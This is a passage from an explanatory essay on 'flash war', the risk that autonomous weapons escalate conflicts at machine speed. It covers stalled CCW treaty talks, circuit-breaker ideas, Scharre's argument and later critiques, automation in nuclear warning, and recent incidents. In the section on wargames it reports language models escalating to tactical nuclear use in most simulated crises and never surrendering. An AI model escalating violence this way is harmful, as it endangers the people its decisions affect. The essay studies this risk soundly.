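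Russia held up the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened over the last night. A "protocol", which would have been a treaty, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three that phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate".

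The 128 member countries therefore have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, and they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, regards this as a failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

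Scharre's 2018 prediction that a comprehensive ban was unlikely has held up so far. This outcome is weaker evidence for his reasons, because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, and Russia could have blocked a treaty even if autonomous weapons had met four of his five conditions. The CCW also has not adopted the narrower rules he thought more realistic, such as a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

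Supporters of a treaty can pursue it outside Geneva, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that discussions had already spread from Geneva to New York in 2025. No single country has a veto in the General Assembly there. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the countries whose machines are most likely to interact dangerously.

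### Could a war have a circuit breaker?

No outside body can halt a war the way a stock exchange halts trading, so rival militaries would each have to restrain themselves. The simplest way is to limit in advance what a weapon can do. If a drone can attack only inside a marked area, for twenty minutes, with two missiles, a software fault can do only limited harm. A country can impose such limits without anyone else's agreement, but they restrict only its own contribution to an accident, not the enemy's response.

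An automatic pause is harder to arrange. Suppose Red and Blue each have ten drones, and each drone can destroy one enemy drone every ten seconds. If Blue's drones stop firing for ten seconds and Red's do not, Blue loses all ten. Both sides would be better off if both paused, but neither wants to pause first, and neither can tell whether the other's software includes a pause.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that one country could begin by announcing that its autonomous systems will fire only if fired upon. If its rivals did the same, no machine would shoot first. In the imaginary clash over the strait, this would have helped only if both sides had agreed that jamming does not count as an attack. The policy also lets the enemy shoot first, and Shugart argues that in naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins. A country might accept that risk to a patrol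 drone but not to an aircraft carrier.

A badly designed pause can make things worse, as happened in China's stock markets in January 2016. A new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5% and closed the markets for the day at 7%. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors who saw the first one coming had a reason to sell before the second locked them in. The breaker closed the markets early on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it. Similarly, a commander who knew that all weapons would freeze after a certain number of losses might fire as many weapons as possible before the freeze.

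Hotlines are too slow to interrupt a ten-second exchange, but they could help afterwards, when leaders are deciding what it meant. American and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. A call might settle the question in that time if the other side answered. In 2024, Shugart wrote that China had frequently rejected American efforts to restore military links, apparently because it saw such links as a reward for good behaviour, and so was least willing to talk when relations were worst.

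## How has the argument fared since 2018?

The idea of a flash war has spread more widely than Scharre's essay. Writers on AI risk now use the phrase without crediting anyone, and scholars who discuss the argument mostly cite other works, some of them older than the essay.

### An argument already in circulation

*Speed Kills* (Altmann and Sauer, 2016) described something very like a flash war two years before Scharre's article. In its scenario, two swarms of armed drones are close together during a crisis. Either swarm could destroy the other in the few seconds a missile takes to arrive, so each side's software would have to fire quickly or risk losing its weapons. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, or an ordinary software bug, could set off a "counter-attack" when nobody had attacked.

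The blog post already used the stock market as a warning. A year later, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) added the 2010 flash crash, the circuit breakers that limit such crashes, and the point that no authority above states can enforce shared rules. They drew on Scharre, quoting his 2015 article about drone swarms and citing his 2016 report on operational risk. Scharre's essay therefore brought to a wide audience an argument that he and others had already been developing.

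Altmann and Sauer also give a simpler example than the flash crash. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used software to price an out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of adjustments multiplied the price by about 1.27, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. The textbook reached $23.7 million before one seller noticed.

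Neither pricing rule looks dangerous on its own, and the same could be true of two militaries' rules for returning fire. Suppose Red's drones answer any attack with 90% of the force they received, and Blue's with 120%. Each full exchange is 8% more violent than the last (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), even though Red programmed its drones to show restraint. A runaway interaction also need not be fast, since the one over the textbook's price went on for weeks because nobody was watching.

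Unlike Scharre, Altmann and Sauer conclude that autonomous weapons should be banned. They doubt that states with such weapons would accept a narrower agreement to limit how the weapons interact, because it would reduce their military capability too much. To check compliance with a ban, they suggest putting a "glass box" in each weapon to record the data passing between it and its operator. A government accused of cheating would have to produce the record. This might deter cheating, but investigators would see the record only after the weapons had been fired.

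They also note that their escalation mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons. A military can use such weapons against a less advanced enemy for years without learning much about the risk of a flash war.

### Flash war in the literature on AI risk

Later works that cite the essay itself are hard to find. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a passage on flash war that closely resembles Scharre's argument, including the comparison with the 2010 flash crash. The passage cites economists on the crash but gives no source for the idea of flash war. The paper does cite Scharre's book *Army of None*, but for what autonomous weapons are. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) expresses the same worry about automated escalation but credits other scholars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the comparison with flash crashes.

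Scharre's book and talks may well have done more than the essay to spread the phrase. The argument is also simple, and anyone who knows about the flash crash and automated weapons has most of what they need to reach it independently.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds an example from cyberspace. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. A later version might also have struck back without human involvement. Two countries with such systems would have much of what a flash war requires.

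Otherwise, the surveys mainly describe worse consequences. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), countries entrust their defence to fleets of tens of millions of drones with fixed "red lines". One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious red line, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. This scenario illustrates what might happen but provides no new evidence that it would. It also leaves out the restraints that Scharre emphasises, such as the time it takes to move weapons.

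*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives a reason why governments might knowingly accept the dangers of automation. Leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war without automation might prefer a 10% chance of catastrophe with it. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning extends Scharre's account of rivalry to leaders who understand the risk.

### What Scharre says now

Scharre returned to the subject in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit with a podcast. His think tank's announcement, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (CNAS, 2025), describes the world as "hurtling toward" a battlefield singularity. In the interview, Scharre expects the singularity to take much longer than that phrase suggests. Over the next five to ten years he foresees more drones with a little more autonomy, and isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms might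 follow in 15 to 20 years, and something like a battlefield singularity in 30 or 40.

Scharre thinks the main obstacle is getting militaries to adopt the technology. He gives the example of US Air Force drone pilots, who wear flight suits and sit in a kind of cockpit on the ground. The Army, which cares less about pilots, calls its drone crews "operators" and was quicker to automate take-off and landing. If he is right about the obstacle, rapid progress in AI may not bring the date forward by much, but a major war might, since he also says militaries change according to what works on the battlefield.

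He is also more specific about physical limits. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, and an exchange could last several hours. A ground invasion would take days at least. Better software would let each side launch more weapons at once and coordinate them better, but would not make them fly much faster. Cyberspace is again the exception, as Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

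On this account, most of a future war would be slower than a flash crash, even if individual clashes between drones were over in seconds.

Scharre still doubts that software would understand the purpose behind an order the way a person does. He adds that if a machine does something surprising, the other side may not know whether its owner intended it. This could make a crisis worse even if both governments had a week to think about it.

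### Can automation buy time?

A year after the essay, Scharre co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a more balanced account of automation and nuclear risk. Like the essay, it argues that war at machine speed could make nuclear powers more dangerous to one another. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons before it could respond might put them on higher alert, let field commanders launch them, or plan to strike first.

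But they also argue that automation could give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need ten minutes to confirm the warning, the president has 20 minutes to decide. Software that confirms it in one minute would leave 29. Whether speed is dangerous therefore depends a great deal on the task, because detecting an attack sooner gives people more time to think and firing sooner gives them less.

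The extra nine minutes are useful only if the software is right. Engineers have no records of real nuclear attacks to train or test it on, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that a system that performs well in peacetime could lull leaders into trusting it in a crisis. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre suggests a safer use for AI, which is to generate reasons an alarm might be false, such as a training tape loaded by mistake or a scientific rocket mistaken for a missile. This would deliberately bias the system towards caution, an acceptable risk for a country whose forces would survive a first strike.

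Horowitz also examined the problem on his own in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". The article concentrates on the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control that comes with it, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk. Commanders want the speed but don't want to lose control.

He sets out both sides at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and says no empirical evidence settles the matter. He thinks the danger will change as militaries gain experience. The most dangerous stage is the first, when people trust a new system too much. Accidents and disappointments may then make them trust it too little, and eventually their expectations come to match what it can do. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did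 worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had missed, and followed its advice even when other reliable information contradicted it.

Horowitz also expects some countries to take more risks than others. A government that is confident its nuclear forces could survive an attack has little reason to hand decisions to unreliable software. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted. This prediction is more specific than the essay's account of a general race for speed, and evidence could eventually show whether it is right.

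### Would leaders give up control?

The sceptics' best argument is that leaders hate to give up their freedom to decide. A president who has automated the response to an attack can no longer choose to absorb a small loss and negotiate. Horowitz adds that militaries want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its adoption by the American armed forces. In 2022, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

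History also seems to support the sceptics, which is awkward for the essay. Horowitz and colleagues, including Scharre, write that there are no known cases of accidental war. They say accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation.

However, a clean record over a few dozen incidents cannot rule out a substantial risk. If every serious incident had a 9.5% chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that 30 incidents would pass without a war.

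People also had time to think in many of the past incidents. Altmann and Sauer point out that officers could double-check false nuclear alarms during the Cold War because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Drones facing each other at close range would leave no time to check. A good record at human speed is therefore a poor guide to what would happen at machine speed, though it remains relevant to long-range missiles, which still take as long to arrive.

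Leaders are also likely to be most cautious about nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional forces, where a flash war would probably begin. A wish for control can also encourage automation. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and might prefer robots run by a few loyal officers. This would reduce the threat of a coup, but it would not make it easier to stop two drones that had started shooting at each other.

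### What wargames and AI models can show

The experiment that bears most directly on speed is a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players managed a crisis in East Asia between forces that had many autonomous systems, and could choose how much freedom to give their machines. The systems' speed did lead to escalation that the players had not intended.

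Players also gave their machines more autonomy to signal resolve. Scharre's essay does not discuss this reason to automate. It is worrying because a government would give up some of its ability to hold fire in the middle of a crisis. The game makes inadvertent escalation through speed more plausible, but a single game with imaginary weapons cannot show how likely it is.

Tests of language models have produced more dramatic results. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. In an earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries in each simulation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites this study as evidence that AI systems recommend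 more aggressive actions than human strategists, but the study had no human players.

These tests measure judgment rather than speed. The models take turns, and the game doesn't advance until each has finished, so a model that chose a nuclear strike after an hour would get the same result as one that chose it in a second. The findings are a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about nuclear weapons, but they provide little evidence about flash war.

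### Three recent cases

Real accidents and attacks since 2018 offer some evidence as well, though none of the three cases below was a flash war.

In July 2026, a Russian drone reportedly guided by AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The software may have chosen the target, possibly in a fraction of a second, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon. Or an operator may have chosen the target and used the software only to steer the drone towards it. In either case, no second automated system responded to the first. Russia and Ukraine had also been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so the attack could not show how a machine might start one.

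In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members survived. The ship's Aegis system can fire by itself, but in this case people decided to shoot. They had misidentified the jet, thought they were under attack and had little time to check. The jet did not fire back, and no enemy system took part. Like the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the incident supports Scharre's warning about accidents with complex weapons, even when a person makes the final decision.

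The third case came closer to causing a crisis between nuclear powers. In spring 2026, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that AI had helped to produce, as CNN revealed that September. Officials caught the error just before the operation. People decided to act on the report and later to call the operation off, all at human speed, and no Chinese automated system was involved. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen a deliberate American act and might have responded to it as one. The preparations gave officials time to find the error, which they would not have had if a machine had been authorised to act on the report immediately.
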